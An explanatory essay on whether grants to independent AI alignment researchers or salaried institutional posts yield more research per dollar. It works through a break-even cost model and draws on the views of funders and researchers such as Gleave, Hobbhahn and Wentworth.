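# Independent and institutional alignment research: how much does each yield per dollar?

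## What is being compared

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still in control. This is roughly the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so much of the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

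A funder of alignment research can give money directly to a person, who works alone on a question they chose, or to an organization, which hires researchers, gives them a place to work and directs their work to varying degrees. People in the field disagree about which buys more research per dollar. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much a good supervisor adds, and partly because they use "independent", "cost" and "value" in different senses.

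### Independent and institutional

An independent researcher lives on a grant or savings and does research without an employer directing the work. John Wentworth, who received his first grant in late 2019, described this life from experience in his 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He uses "independent" to mean self-employed. Nobody gives the researcher an agenda, so they have to work out what is worth doing and then explain it to people who think in other terms. Wentworth doesn't count working under a mentor as independent in the broader sense, even though someone who does so may be self-employed on paper.

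An institutional role is a salaried research post at a nonprofit, a university, a company or a government institute. Employers vary a lot in how much they direct the research. A tenured professor may have as much freedom as any grantee. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, work "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", according to its recruiting page.

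"Independent" research can mean research done outside the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, or research done without the backing of any institution. OpenAI used the first meaning in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, when it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the grant fund that UK AISI set up. The recipients UK AISI highlights include economics professors at Yale and MIT, two researchers at Stanford, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly everyone on that list has an institution behind them. A claim that independent research gets too little money, or a great deal, is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

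### Fellowships, sponsors and small groups

Many researchers don't fit cleanly into either category. MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in Berkeley and London, runs a 12-week fellowship that gives each fellow a stipend, housing, a computing budget, a mentor from a lab or research organization, and a research manager. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. Anthropic runs a similar four-month programme in which its own researchers lead the projects. When it launched the programme in 2024, Anthropic said that fellows would not officially be its employees.

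A fellow has a contract similar to an independent researcher's but gets much of the supervision an employee would. These programmes are also partly a way to recruit. Over 40% of Anthropic's earlier fellows received a full-time offer, so counting only the papers they wrote during the fellowship would miss some of what the funder paid for.

Fiscal sponsorship combines independent and institutional research in a different way. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organization that receives and administers a grant for a person or group without legal status of its own, usually for a fee. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes an arrangement in which the sponsor, an American nonprofit, holds the money, pays the team, keeps the books and files the tax returns. The researchers do the research, raise the funds and manage their own people. The fee is about 7% of what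 the project spends, and the project has to spend at least $100,000 a year.

According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro, another American sponsor, usually charges a fee of 5% to 10%, and the project legally becomes Ashgro's project and its lead becomes Ashgro's employee. A lone researcher with a grant can therefore have an employer and still be independent by the definition above, since the employer doesn't direct the work. Under this model, however, the sponsor has ultimate control of the project's assets, as *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explains, and would also sponsor any work visa.

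Informal groups of two to five people share a question, and often a grant, with no management above them. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, forms similar teams around projects chosen in advance. Ashgro names a new five-person organization as a typical client, so a group can draw salaries for quite a while before it has to set up its own legal entity. Members have colleagues who may catch their mistakes, and the group has very little overhead.

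### Who pays

Governments, AI companies and private philanthropy fund alignment research, and the Alignment Project draws on all three. Its awards ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers.

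Individuals without an institution depend mostly on philanthropy. As of late 2026 the field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), finds most of its grants through its own research. Its *Apply for Funding* page lists open programmes, including one that supports people at any career stage who want to move into work on catastrophic risks. An earlier version of that programme's terms, Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, gives examples such as a professor on a one-year sabbatical and a recent PhD who needs four months to learn a new subject.

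Smaller funders are more willing to write small cheques:

- EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which in 2026 replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organizations and new projects.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has made 1,359 "rapid grants" worth $4.3 million and 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. That works out at about $3,200 and $63,000 apiece, and biosecurity gets some of it.
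- Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people with good contacts in the field, who may pass the money to independent researchers.
- *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform that expects to move about $20 million in its first round, handles grants to individuals as well as to charities and companies.
- The Foresight Institute's current call, in Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, bundles a grant with office space and computing, which gives a grantee some of what an employer would.

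Much of this money pays for new starts, such as a career change, a pilot project or a first year of research. Researchers who have worked independently for several years and want to continue fit few of these descriptions. Grantees as a group are therefore likely to be less experienced than salaried researchers, which complicates any comparison between the two forms. A difference in papers per person would partly reflect seniority rather than the form of funding.

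### Value per dollar

Let Q be the quality-adjusted output that a funder expects from one person in one year, and let C be the full cost of that year. Value per dollar is then

V = Q / C

"Quality-adjusted" means that a year of research counts for more when its results are more useful. The quality-adjusted research year (QARY) of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, is one attempt at such a unit. Q has to be a mean over many possible outcomes. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If that's right, looking at a typical grant will give a misleading estimate of Q.

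Full cost is everything spent to obtain the year of research: pay, benefits, management, compute (time on the chips that run AI models), overhead such as offices and accounting, and the funder's own time. Pay can be less than half of the total. MATS gives its fellows $6,400 a month for living expenses, and it gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute.

People forget to count the funder's time. AISI assessed about 13 applications for every grant it made, so it also spent time on about 12 that it didn't fund. Funding ten researchers individually takes ten decisions, while funding an organization that employs them may take only one. EA Funds says that funders who work at the scale of established organizations rarely have time to evaluate small grants. Manifund's post *Regranting in 2026* adds that it will be hard to increase the capacity to allocate money as fast as the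 amount of money grows.

Now write Qᵢ and Cᵢ for an independent researcher, and Qₒ and Cₒ for one in an organization. The independent gives more value per dollar when

Qᵢ / Cᵢ > Qₒ / Cₒ

All four quantities are positive, so one may multiply both sides by Cᵢ and divide both by Qₒ:

Qᵢ / Qₒ > Cᵢ / Cₒ

An independent researcher yields more per dollar than an institutional one when the independent's relative output exceeds their relative cost. Relative output and relative cost are the independent's output and cost as shares of the institutional researcher's. The relative cost is therefore the break-even ratio.

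Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the full annual cost is $100,000 for an independent researcher and $250,000 for an institutional one. The break-even ratio is 100,000 / 250,000, or 40%, so the independent must produce more than 40% as much as the institutional researcher to yield more per dollar. A million dollars funds ten independents or four institutional researchers for a year. If each independent produces half as much as an institutional researcher, the ten produce as much as five institutional researchers, or 25% more than the four. If each produces 30% as much, the ten produce as much as three, or 25% less than the four.

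The ratio is sensitive to which costs are included. A sponsor's fee of 7% raises the independent's cost to $107,000 and the threshold to about 43%. Adding $50,000 for compute to the original $100,000 raises the threshold to 60%. If the institutional researcher costs $400,000 once management and the office are counted, the threshold falls to 25%. Two people can therefore agree about how good independents are and still disagree about whether to fund them because one of them left out a cost.

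The skew in outcomes matters here too. Imagine twenty grants at the original prices, of which nineteen produce nothing and one produces as much as ten institutional researcher-years. The average is half a researcher-year per grant, comfortably above 40%. The median is zero. A sceptic who reads through the grant reports will find almost nothing but failures, and the programme will still have been the better buy. (Whether real grants look like this is a separate matter. No published study seems to have measured the left-hand side of the inequality directly.)

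### The next dollar

The calculations so far have used average value, which is total output divided by total spending. Funders usually need to know the marginal value, which is how much the next dollar adds. Some grantmakers estimate this as part of their procedure. In the round reported in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, evaluators provided marginal utility functions for the applicants, which estimate how much good further money would do as the grant grew.

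Adding a researcher can cost an organization less or more than its average cost per researcher. An imaginary organization spends $2.5 million on ten researchers, including $500,000 for a director, an accountant and a lease, so the average researcher costs $250,000. An eleventh who fits into the existing office costs $200,000, so an independent researcher at $100,000 has to produce 50% as much to match the eleventh's yield per dollar. But if the director is already busy and the eleventh hire requires a second manager, the added cost might be $350,000 and the threshold about 29%.

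Something similar happens with grants to individuals. A funder who can tell good applicants from bad will fund the best ones first, so the next grant goes to someone near the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder still pays. Judging the next grantee by the achievements of past ones therefore likely overestimates him or her. Donors who choose alone tend to find the most visible projects, which EA Funds points out are disproportionately those that least need a marginal dollar.

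A funder also has to subtract the research that would have happened without the grant. Applicants for BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* must explain what the money would change, such as letting them start earlier or work full-time instead of in the evenings, but they don't have to show that the career move would be impossible without it.

This comparison is meant for a funder deciding where the next dollar should go. A researcher deciding where to work faces a different question. Suppose she would produce one unit of research a year in a lab that has offered her a job, and half a unit alone. If the lab position costs $250,000 a year and a grant for her to work alone costs $100,000, the grant is the better use of a funder's dollar, but the job is the better use of her year (leaving aside whoever else the lab would have hired). Both calculations are correct. They give different answers because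 the funder is trying to get the most research from a limited budget, while she has a limited number of working years.

The two answers get closer as money becomes plentiful, because capable people's time is then what is scarce. This could happen. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes, and it expects a shortage of organizations that can use the money.

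The same person may also be worth funding in one form and not in the other. OpenAI says that labs have an advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but none in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual and theoretical work. Suppose a funder requires at least three units per million dollars, with the same invented costs as before. An engineer who studies the insides of large models produces one unit a year in a lab (four per million dollars) and 0.2 alone (two per million), so the funder should pay for her post and turn down her grant application. A theorist produces 0.8 alone (eight per million) and 0.6 on a team whose agenda he thinks is mistaken (2.4 per million), so the funder should give him the grant.

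Sometimes the obstacle is only legal. Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account whose money normally has to go to registered charities. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* notes that an individual who wants money from one has to find a fiscal sponsor or use a platform that handles this. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, cites grants to individuals as an example of what made the fund's work legally complex for the charity that housed it. Immigration rules can also limit which positions a researcher can take. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its staff but for none of its fellows, so a researcher from abroad may be able to take a job there but not a fellowship.

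## The case that grants to individuals buy more

Some donors think philanthropy should start by choosing a person to back. The economist Tyler Cowen runs his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, on this principle. He will consider almost any area that feels important, and he treats a grant as an investment in someone whose judgment of what matters will, he thinks, very often be better than his own. Donors who apply this principle to alignment claim that a dollar given directly to a capable researcher buys more than a dollar given to an organization that might employ the same researcher.

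Most people who favor grants to individuals don't favor them for all charity. They are happy with the Against Malaria Foundation, whose results donors can count. They prefer individuals when results are hard to measure, and it's very hard to measure how much a year of research has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They also concede that most philanthropists probably shouldn't give this way, although they think more should than currently do.

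By "funding a person", supporters mean that the grantee has the final say over how to use the money, perhaps within limits, and that the funder judges the person's abilities and record more than a project plan. Anyone worth funding will still have a project and probably some collaborators. Some arguments for funding people favor working without an employer and others favor working without a fixed plan, so they don't all support the same kind of grant.

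### Overhead

If one person can do the research, paying that person directly avoids most of an organization's overhead, including the work of getting donors' attention. The amount saved depends on the organization.

Supporters think that organizations also waste money in ways that don't appear in their budgets. A company that provides nothing of value eventually fails, but a nonprofit may carry on for years if nobody can measure its results. As it grows, its staff spend more time coordinating. An organization with a lot of cash also attracts people who care more about the money than the mission. Small grants attract these people less, although they may turn to the grantmakers instead.

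Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who has made small grants to individuals, makes a similar complaint about philanthropy in general. She thinks its legal requirements create an enormous amount of bureaucracy, and that people who want to support someone's work should just get in touch and send money, which they can do without being rich. She expects the earliest funding for new efforts to come from private donors, because institutions have little incentive to provide it.

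Sceptics ask how funding an individual rather than a small team would supply the feedback that nonprofits lack, since a lone grantee has no customers either. Supporters answer that a funder can more easily see what the money did when only one person spent it. This is true up to a point. The funder can see that a grantee spent eight months on a theory and wrote two posts about it, but whether the theory will ever help anyone align an AI system is as hard to tell as if ten people had worked on it. The argument favours small recipients, but a team of three's spending would be nearly as easy to follow as one person's.

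Another objection is that no one person can do everything. Supporters reply that an individual can have collaborators without a formal organization. This works well when the collaborators already have salaries. If they each need a grant too, somebody has to apply several times and keep the group together in between, which is a kind of overhead even if it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

### Freedom to change course

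A researcher with an unrestricted grant can drop a project as soon as it looks hopeless, or change collaborators, without asking permission. An employee may need approval from a manager, who may have promised the project to a donor. Supporters of individual grants think researchers who are good at solving problems tend to be good at choosing them, so a funder who has found a good researcher should let her choose her own problems. They also cite studies in which scientists funded as individuals produced more novel ideas and more high-impact papers than scientists funded for specific projects.

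The same freedom lets a researcher pursue an agenda that no employer wants. Every organization narrows its purpose, formally or by habit, and this leaves the least room for the strangest ideas. Most strange ideas are bad, but alignment is a young field with no settled methods, and supporters of individual grants think it should try many approaches. Colleagues tend to make similar predictions and favour similar approaches, while twenty people working separately might have twenty different views, one of which might prove very valuable.

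It is uncertain whether independent researchers' approaches would really differ. Many could work within an established framework, alongside people in organizations, instead of inventing their own theories. Twenty grantees who all impressed the same funder may also think alike. Some researchers doubt that the field needs more idiosyncratic frameworks, and would rather see people apply several existing ones to the same problem.

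Independent researchers can drop a failing project, but they may also persist with it. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, who said the fund had supported more independent researchers than almost any other funder, thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste years and have a bad time. The manager still expected many excellent things to come out of independent research, but saw the danger as a reason to consider each grant carefully.

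One critic of the fund's caution compared independent research with graduate school. The critic argued that a PhD lasts five to ten times as long as a typical grant for independent research, so a funder who worries about wasted years should worry five to ten times as much about PhDs. The fund manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. But risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length of a programme, because many people whom a PhD doesn't suit leave early. The critic also suggested telling grantees that they could quit at any time and return the rest of the money, which the manager thought the fund had done a few times. This seems like an easy fix, though a grantee who has no job to go to may not want to use it.

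If an employee quits, falls ill or loses interest in alignment, the employer can hire someone else and continue the project, whereas a project that depends on one grantee usually ends when the grantee stops. Some supporters of individual grants accept this, and would ask of any project whether one person can do it and whether anyone else could replace that person. They also suspect that a few top performers account for most of what an organization achieves. If so, hiring a replacement for one of them wouldn't restore much of the lost research. Being able to replace people matters most for work that many competent engineers could do, such as maintaining a set of tests for new models, and least when the project is one person's unusual idea.

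### Institutional incentives

Some alignment researchers think that institutions change what people work on, often for the worse. They say that many people who joined an AI company to do alignment research now do what is basically capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. In their account, a researcher stops making progress on a hard problem and moves into machine learning engineering because the employer needs engineers. They say that academics also drift into capabilities, or chase prestige in ways that destroy most of the value of their research. Organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but these critics think that much of it does more harm than good.

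In a milder example, a promising researcher moved to a lab and started writing a document to persuade colleagues there about which kinds of research matter. The critic who described the case thought this was better than capabilities work, but it replaced research that had seemed promising.

The break-even calculation changes if output can be harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an institutional researcher produces one unit of useful research a year and also does capabilities work that causes 0.7 units of harm. The net output is 0.3 units. An independent who costs 40% as much then has to produce more than 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 units to be the better buy, compared with 0.4 if there were no harm. If the harm exceeds one unit, the institutional researcher's net output is negative, and even a grantee who produces nothing is better value at any price. People who believe that much institutional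 output is harmful will therefore favour independents almost regardless of costs. People who think that the harm is small, or that alignment researchers learn a lot from working on capable models, can draw the opposite conclusion from the same papers.

Most evidence on the strength of the commercial pull comes from people's own accounts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. He remembers being relatively well insulated, with room for research that had no commercial application, even as the company's commercial side was starting up. He thinks staying insulated now is "probably somewhat different". This supports the critics on the direction of change, but Hilton was guessing about the period after he left, and his firsthand experience was of a company that left researchers fairly free.

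The argument also applies less to donors than it first appears to. OpenAI and Anthropic pay their own staff, so a donor rarely has to choose between funding an independent researcher and funding a post at a frontier lab. The alternative is usually a nonprofit or a university group, where researchers face less pressure to do commercial work but may face more to seek prestige. Labs matter to the donor mainly because an applicant might go to one without a grant. If the applicant would otherwise take a lab job and drift into capabilities work, the grant buys a year of research and also prevents some harm, though very little if the lab would hire someone else to do that work.

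Independents also have an incentive to choose projects that a funder can understand quickly, because they need another grant in a year or so and such projects are easier to renew. *Notes on Patronage*, a more recent essay for people who feel torn between a job and the work they consider important, predicts that many new patrons will soon appear and that many of them will see the world much as its readers do. A researcher with such a patron would have less need to disguise an odd project as a conventional one. But a patron who shares a grantee's assumptions is also less likely to notice when they are wrong. It's also unclear how popular this kind of giving is now. Small grants with no strings attached were popular between about 2021 and 2023, but at least one person who works in the field feels that they have since gone somewhat out of fashion.

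### Judging people and judging organizations

Supporters of grants to individuals think that people are easier to evaluate than organizations when results are hard to quantify. One thinks it takes less than an hour to get a good idea of how promising someone is. Academic achievements and other early signs of ability help, and a donor who knows a field well can ask around. To evaluate an organization, the donor has to judge its strategy, its management team and a dozen employees, and then guess what one more dollar would change.

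The best evidence for this comes from a donor who gave several thousand dollars each, unasked, to friends who were short of money while doing important work. The donor reports that a strong majority of these friends later won large grants and contracts from well-respected organizations, after years of polishing their projects and making them easier for outsiders to understand. The donor could act early because friends will listen to a two-hour explanation that no grant committee would sit through.

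The record is encouraging, but it can't show how much the gifts achieved. The donor chose people who already seemed impressive, and some of them would presumably have succeeded anyway. The account is also the donor's own, and it has no comparison group of similar friends who received nothing. It does suggest that this donor could recognise, years in advance, people whom institutional funders would later want to support. The donor warned others that their results would only be as good as their judgement of character and ability.

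Opponents think it is easier to choose a good organization than a good individual. They argue that a philanthropist who spends less than five hours a week on giving, and gives less than $200,000 a year, can fairly easily list reasonable organizations and choose one that is acceptably likely to be effective, while picking exceptional individuals is difficult and mistakes are common. The supporter who claimed that an hour is enough agreed that this was a crux, and thought the answer depended on what a donor wanted to achieve.

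The two sides disagree partly because they apply different standards. The opponents want a choice that is good enough, and an established organization's public record helps them make one. The supporters want to find the few people whose work will matter a great deal, and they can tolerate many mistakes. Asparouhova expects a patron's portfolio to yield "a lot of nothing and a couple of big hits". A donor who can't afford many grants may never fund one of the hits.

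Judging people also takes much less time for a donor who already knows them. Helium Grants, a personal programme, received about 4,000 applications in two years and gave nearly $40,000 to 26 people, or about $1,500 each. Its founder then put it on indefinite hiatus to work on other things. At an hour per application, the founder would have spent two years reading full-time and given away about $10 per hour, though the founder surely read most of them faster than that. A donor can easily spend an hour judging one promising friend, but when 150 strangers apply for each grant, an hour on each adds up to 150 hours per grant.

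Regranting through Manifund is one way to use personal knowledge when giving out larger sums. A commenter on *announcing manifund regrants* with grantmaking experience wanted to add a back office, with at least one full-time person gathering information about people and teams for all the regrantors. The commenter did grantmaking best as part of a team, and was generally a lot more enthusiastic about supporting sizeable organizations than tiny ones. A back office would probably improve the regrantors' decisions, but it would need salaries and a manager, so the funder would take on some of the overhead that a direct grant avoids.

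### The average and the best

Many people in alignment believe that most researchers do worse work on their own than they would in a university, a nonprofit or a company. Some defenders of independent research reply that most of the best work comes from independents and very small organizations, even though many independents never get established. Both claims can be true, because the first compares how a typical researcher would do in each setting, while the second is about where the few most valuable results came from.

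The second claim also doesn't show which form yields more per dollar, because it gives independents' share of the best work but not the number of people who were trying to produce it. Suppose a field has 300 independents at $100,000 a year and 100 institutional researchers at $250,000 a year, and independents write six of the year's ten best papers. An institutional researcher is then twice as likely to write one of them (4% against 2%), but the independents cost $5 million per best paper ($30 million in total) and the institutional researchers cost $6.25 million ($25 million in total). If there were 500 independents and they wrote the same six papers, each of those papers would cost about $8.3 million. Supporters of the claim don't give the number of people or the cost, so a funder can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

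The comparison also depends on who counts as independent. The claim about the best work relies partly on Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), two alignment nonprofits that one supporter described some years ago as being like teams of three or four people. But both are organizations that pay salaries. If three of the six independent papers in the example came from groups like these, counting them as institutional would change the split from six independent and four institutional papers to three independent and seven institutional.

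Small groups have some of the advantages of both institutions and independent researchers. Their members have colleagues to check their work but can still change direction quickly, and a donor can get to know all of them in an afternoon. A funder impressed by what Redwood and ARC produced when they were small has a reason to fund more small organizations, but only a weak one to fund people working alone.

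## The case that institutional roles buy more

In a public Q&A in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's volunteer managers, said he had a hunch that most independent researchers get less done than they would at an organization, so he set a somewhat higher bar for funding them. Gleave was then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley working on technical AI safety (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Some of the other managers thought independents tend to be more productive, partly because academic and industry labs have bad incentives.

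Gleave knew he was guessing. When someone asked what research would help the fund choose its grants, he said he wanted to understand this trade-off better. He suggested case studies of the most impressive breakthroughs and studies of incentives in academic funding, but doubted they would give a definitive answer.

### What an employer adds

Gleave thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. He was open to funding independent work, but only if there was a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant. He thought organizations offered structure and mentorship, and the only successful research training he had seen was some form of apprenticeship, such as a PhD or a place on a more experienced team. Independent researchers also miss smaller kinds of help. One, asked about the biggest obstacles, put isolation first but also mentioned the lack of proofreading,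 graphic design and an institution to promote the results.

In response to worries about incentives, Gleave said he thought they were misaligned everywhere, and that those created by sympathetic funders were only somewhat better than ordinary academic ones. People who accept the complaint about AI companies can also still prefer institutions. *Reflections on AISI*, an essay about UK AISI, says some research runs most smoothly inside the companies because it needs full access to the newest models. But it argues that groupthink, among other things, keeps the companies' safety teams to a narrow set of strategies. It proposes a thriving group of outside research organizations, which would also offer salaried jobs.

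Gleave's hunch is about one person's output in two settings and doesn't account for cost. At the prices in the earlier example, an employer who only doubles someone's output isn't worth the extra money, so a funder could share the hunch and still give most of the money to independents.

Gleave had a reason to care about output per person as well as total output. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), he wrote that he would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one, although both groups produce eleven units. He argued that people in a larger field spend more time communicating, and that the average researcher's reputation affects who joins later. If he's right, ten independents who together produce as much as five institutional researchers are worth less than those five, though he didn't say how much less.

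Another of his guesses favors independents. Asked what he would do with a billion dollars, he said that even organizations that aren't short of money could probably have 10% to 20% more impact if they invested twice as much in their staff, for example by paying for assistants or for homes near the office. Suppose an organization spends $250,000 on a researcher who produces one unit a year, and another $250,000 adds 0.1 to 0.2 units. Each extra unit then costs $1.25 million to $2.5 million, so an independent at $100,000 would be a better buy if they produced more than 0.04 to 0.08 units. Paying for a new post should produce much more per dollar, but unrestricted money given to an organization that already has plenty may not create one.

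### The higher bar in practice

Adam Shimi, who had a PhD in the theory of distributed computing, asked the fund to support a year of independent alignment research and received $60,000. In the 2021 report, Gleave said that he tended to apply "a fairly high bar to long-term independent research", but that he was more positive about this case for three reasons. Shimi had already learned to do research during his PhD. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, was mentoring him informally for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted to work at an organization eventually, but the pandemic had made it hard to find a position, and Gleave thought it reasonable to support him while he looked.

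An hour a week is about 50 hours a year, and the fund didn't have to pay for it. If that much mentoring provides much of what a supervisor would, a grant with a mentor attached may be cheaper than either a job or a grant alone. But the mentor's employer pays for those hours, and the mentor could have spent them on research.

In the same round, the fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 for independent research, and four of its six managers gave his application the highest possible score. In their report, the managers credited him with a huge amount of high-quality work that had influenced leading safety researchers. Scepticism about the typical independent researcher evidently didn't prevent them from funding one with a strong record.

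Gleave also saw a use for grants to people who weren't yet ready for a job. Employers are cautious because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time, so they often pass over candidates who might turn out to be either excellent or poor. A year of independent work gives them something to show an employer. Gleave called this "bridge" funding. He was hesitant about a large fraction of the field staying independent for long, and if organizations weren't growing fast enough, he preferred to help them grow faster.

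He thought that most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new people properly. But he expected their growth to overtake the growth in talent within three to seven years, after which grants to individuals would make up a smaller share of the fund's spending. It isn't clear that this has happened. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, while an organization that grows by 30% a year slightly more than doubles in that time. But applications are a poor measure of talent, because a programme that becomes famous attracts weak applicants as well as strong ones.

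### Hobbhahn's paradox

Marius Hobbhahn had enjoyed about a year of independent research alongside his PhD when he wrote *Some advice on independent research*, online by January 2023. He points out that independent researchers have to set an agenda, do the research, stay disciplined and notice their own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who can do all of this. Those who can't yet would normally learn it from a mentor, and are unlikely to produce good research without one. So it seems at first that hardly anyone should work independently.

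A funder who accepts this should worry about who applies for grants. If employers hire most of the strong candidates, the remaining applicants will be weaker on average. Gleave made a similar argument about PhD funding in the 2021 report. Strong students can usually find money elsewhere, so a small fund's applicants are disproportionately those whom other funders have rejected.

Hobbhahn calls the paradox "perceived" because he thinks there are many exceptions:

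- A student or other researcher with some training may want a side project, or a short project while changing fields.
- A researcher may have an agenda that isn't a priority for any existing group.
- Some people don't want a full-time job, for example because of their families.
- There may not be enough positions.
- Some people simply want to stay independent, perhaps because of where they live or because they value their freedom.

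In most of these cases nobody is offering the researcher a suitable job, or the researcher doesn't want one. Whether that person would do better work in an organization then doesn't matter much to the funder. The funder has to compare the grant with a post for somebody else. (One reader of Hobbhahn's advice had become independent because few organizations that might have hired him or her would accept remote workers, and moving to another city was out of the question.)

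The exception for unusual agendas is the most favorable to independent research, and Hobbhahn calls Wentworth a very good example of it. But he expects even these researchers to start mentoring others eventually. He reasons that an agenda new and good enough to win funding is probably worth more than one person's time and might in time lead to a new organization. Wentworth had already supervised many of the fellows in an early round of MATS.

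Hobbhahn also describes how a typical independent project goes wrong. A researcher has a plausible idea and gets a grant, but runs into larger obstacles than expected. They reduce the project's scope, then reduce it again. When the money runs low, they publish unfinished work, get some kind comments and move on, dissatisfied. A supervisor might have told them to stop much earlier. Hobbhahn considers this pattern the default, but doesn't say how many projects follow it. He advises independent researchers to find collaborators, seek criticism early and commit to publishing something, which would supply some of what an employer provides.

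### Rejection letters and missing mentors

The paradox depends on institutions having room for capable people. Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build a community of independent researchers, had already questioned this in the fund's 2020 discussion. She argued that even entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was only weak evidence that a person couldn't have done it well. Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited to fund independent work. Gleave largely agreed, saying he often saw extremely talented people rejected by AI PhD programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier.

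A funder should hold a rejection against an applicant only if the employer had plenty of places. Suppose 100 people apply for five places and 30 of them could do the job well. Even if the employer chooses perfectly, 25 of the 95 rejected applicants (26%) are capable, compared with 30% of all the applicants. With 25 places, only five of the 75 rejected applicants (about 7%) would be capable. MATS has few places for the number of people who apply. Transformer describes it as nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

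Linsefors also doubted that independents need mentors in the field. She pointed out that the founders of the first AI safety organizations had none, and that independents in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She saw an organization as a formalized collaboration between independent researchers. She wanted a minority of researchers to stay free of institutional pressures, although she thought having most of them at respectable organizations was good for the field's reputation.

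The founders' example shows that people can do important work without a mentor in their subject. A funder can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who tried at the same time and failed. Some of the founders may also have learned how to do research in another field, as Shimi did. Gleave said he could become more excited about long-term independent work if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers, and that he'd love to be proven wrong.

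### Families, careers and teams

By September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn had become more critical of independent research. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he called it "a temporary solution for a small subset of people" and a band-aid on a much bigger problem. He had recently founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that was hiring at the time, and he warned readers that the essay was "certainly biased".

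Part of his argument is that almost nobody with a family or an established career will risk working independently. In his experience, which he calls anecdotal, women are more reluctant than men. Many people at technology companies have a strong background in machine learning and would leave to join a safety organization, but not to live on a grant. An employer can therefore choose from people who would never apply for an individual grant. If the best candidate for a post is much better than the best candidate for a grant, the post may be worth its higher cost even if working in an organization doesn't make anyone more productive.

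A funder could reduce this problem without creating any posts. Someone with children might refuse a six-month grant but accept one that lasts three years and includes health insurance. But a longer grant wastes more money if it proves to be a mistake. The Long-Term Future Fund backed projects that were likely to fail, in the hope of an occasional big success, but it didn't want to renew a grant that clearly wasn't working, and a three-year grant would delay the decision about whether to renew.

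Hobbhahn also thinks many people strongly prefer the more regular environment of an organization, and that working in a team is more productive and more fun than working alone. He offers no measurements. He had worked both ways, but as the founder of a new organization he had a reason to be optimistic about teams.

He listed the difficulty of getting a grant as another drawback. Thomas Kwa, who thought AI safety was short of money, noted that fewer than half of the latest MATS fellows had received funding for independent research. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that this wasn't necessarily bad. She expected independent research to be incredibly hard for a relatively junior person to do well, so some of those fellows may have been better off without a grant.

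### Groups and new organizations

Hobbhahn proposed starting more organizations because he believed that far more capable people were applying than the existing ones could hire. He thought two to five people could first work together for half a year on independent funding and disband if it went badly. Funding them at that stage would be very similar to making several individual grants, except that the recipients would share a project.

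A commenter on a Long-Term Future Fund post about what the fund could do with more donations asked whether a funder would prefer such a group to equally strong individuals. A fund manager, speaking only personally, thought it unlikely unless the group had some further advantage, such as better mentors or evidence that its members kept one another on track. The manager admitted that being an independent researcher "kinda sucks in a variety of ways" and could imagine that company helps even when nobody can say exactly why. But the manager guessed that the fund's bias, if it had one, slightly favored individuals.

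Other grantmakers were also wary of new organizations. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, commented on Hobbhahn's essay that seed funding often led to complications that academic and career-transition grants didn't, particularly when founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do a PhD or change careers. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who comments as Linch guessed that even with twice the donations, the fund would rather support existing grantees and more independents, including some below its current bar, than most new organizations.

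These funders doubted whether a particular new organization would be good, though they may well have agreed that people do better work in a good one. A junior group has colleagues but may have no experienced supervisor, so it won't necessarily have the advantages Gleave saw in working for an established organization. Hobbhahn thought that many fairly junior people would make decent mentors if they had the chance. Ben West, another commenter, suspected that most people who could found an organization would achieve more as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn replied that this depended partly on whether an existing organization would let them build a team quickly and whether their agenda fit there.

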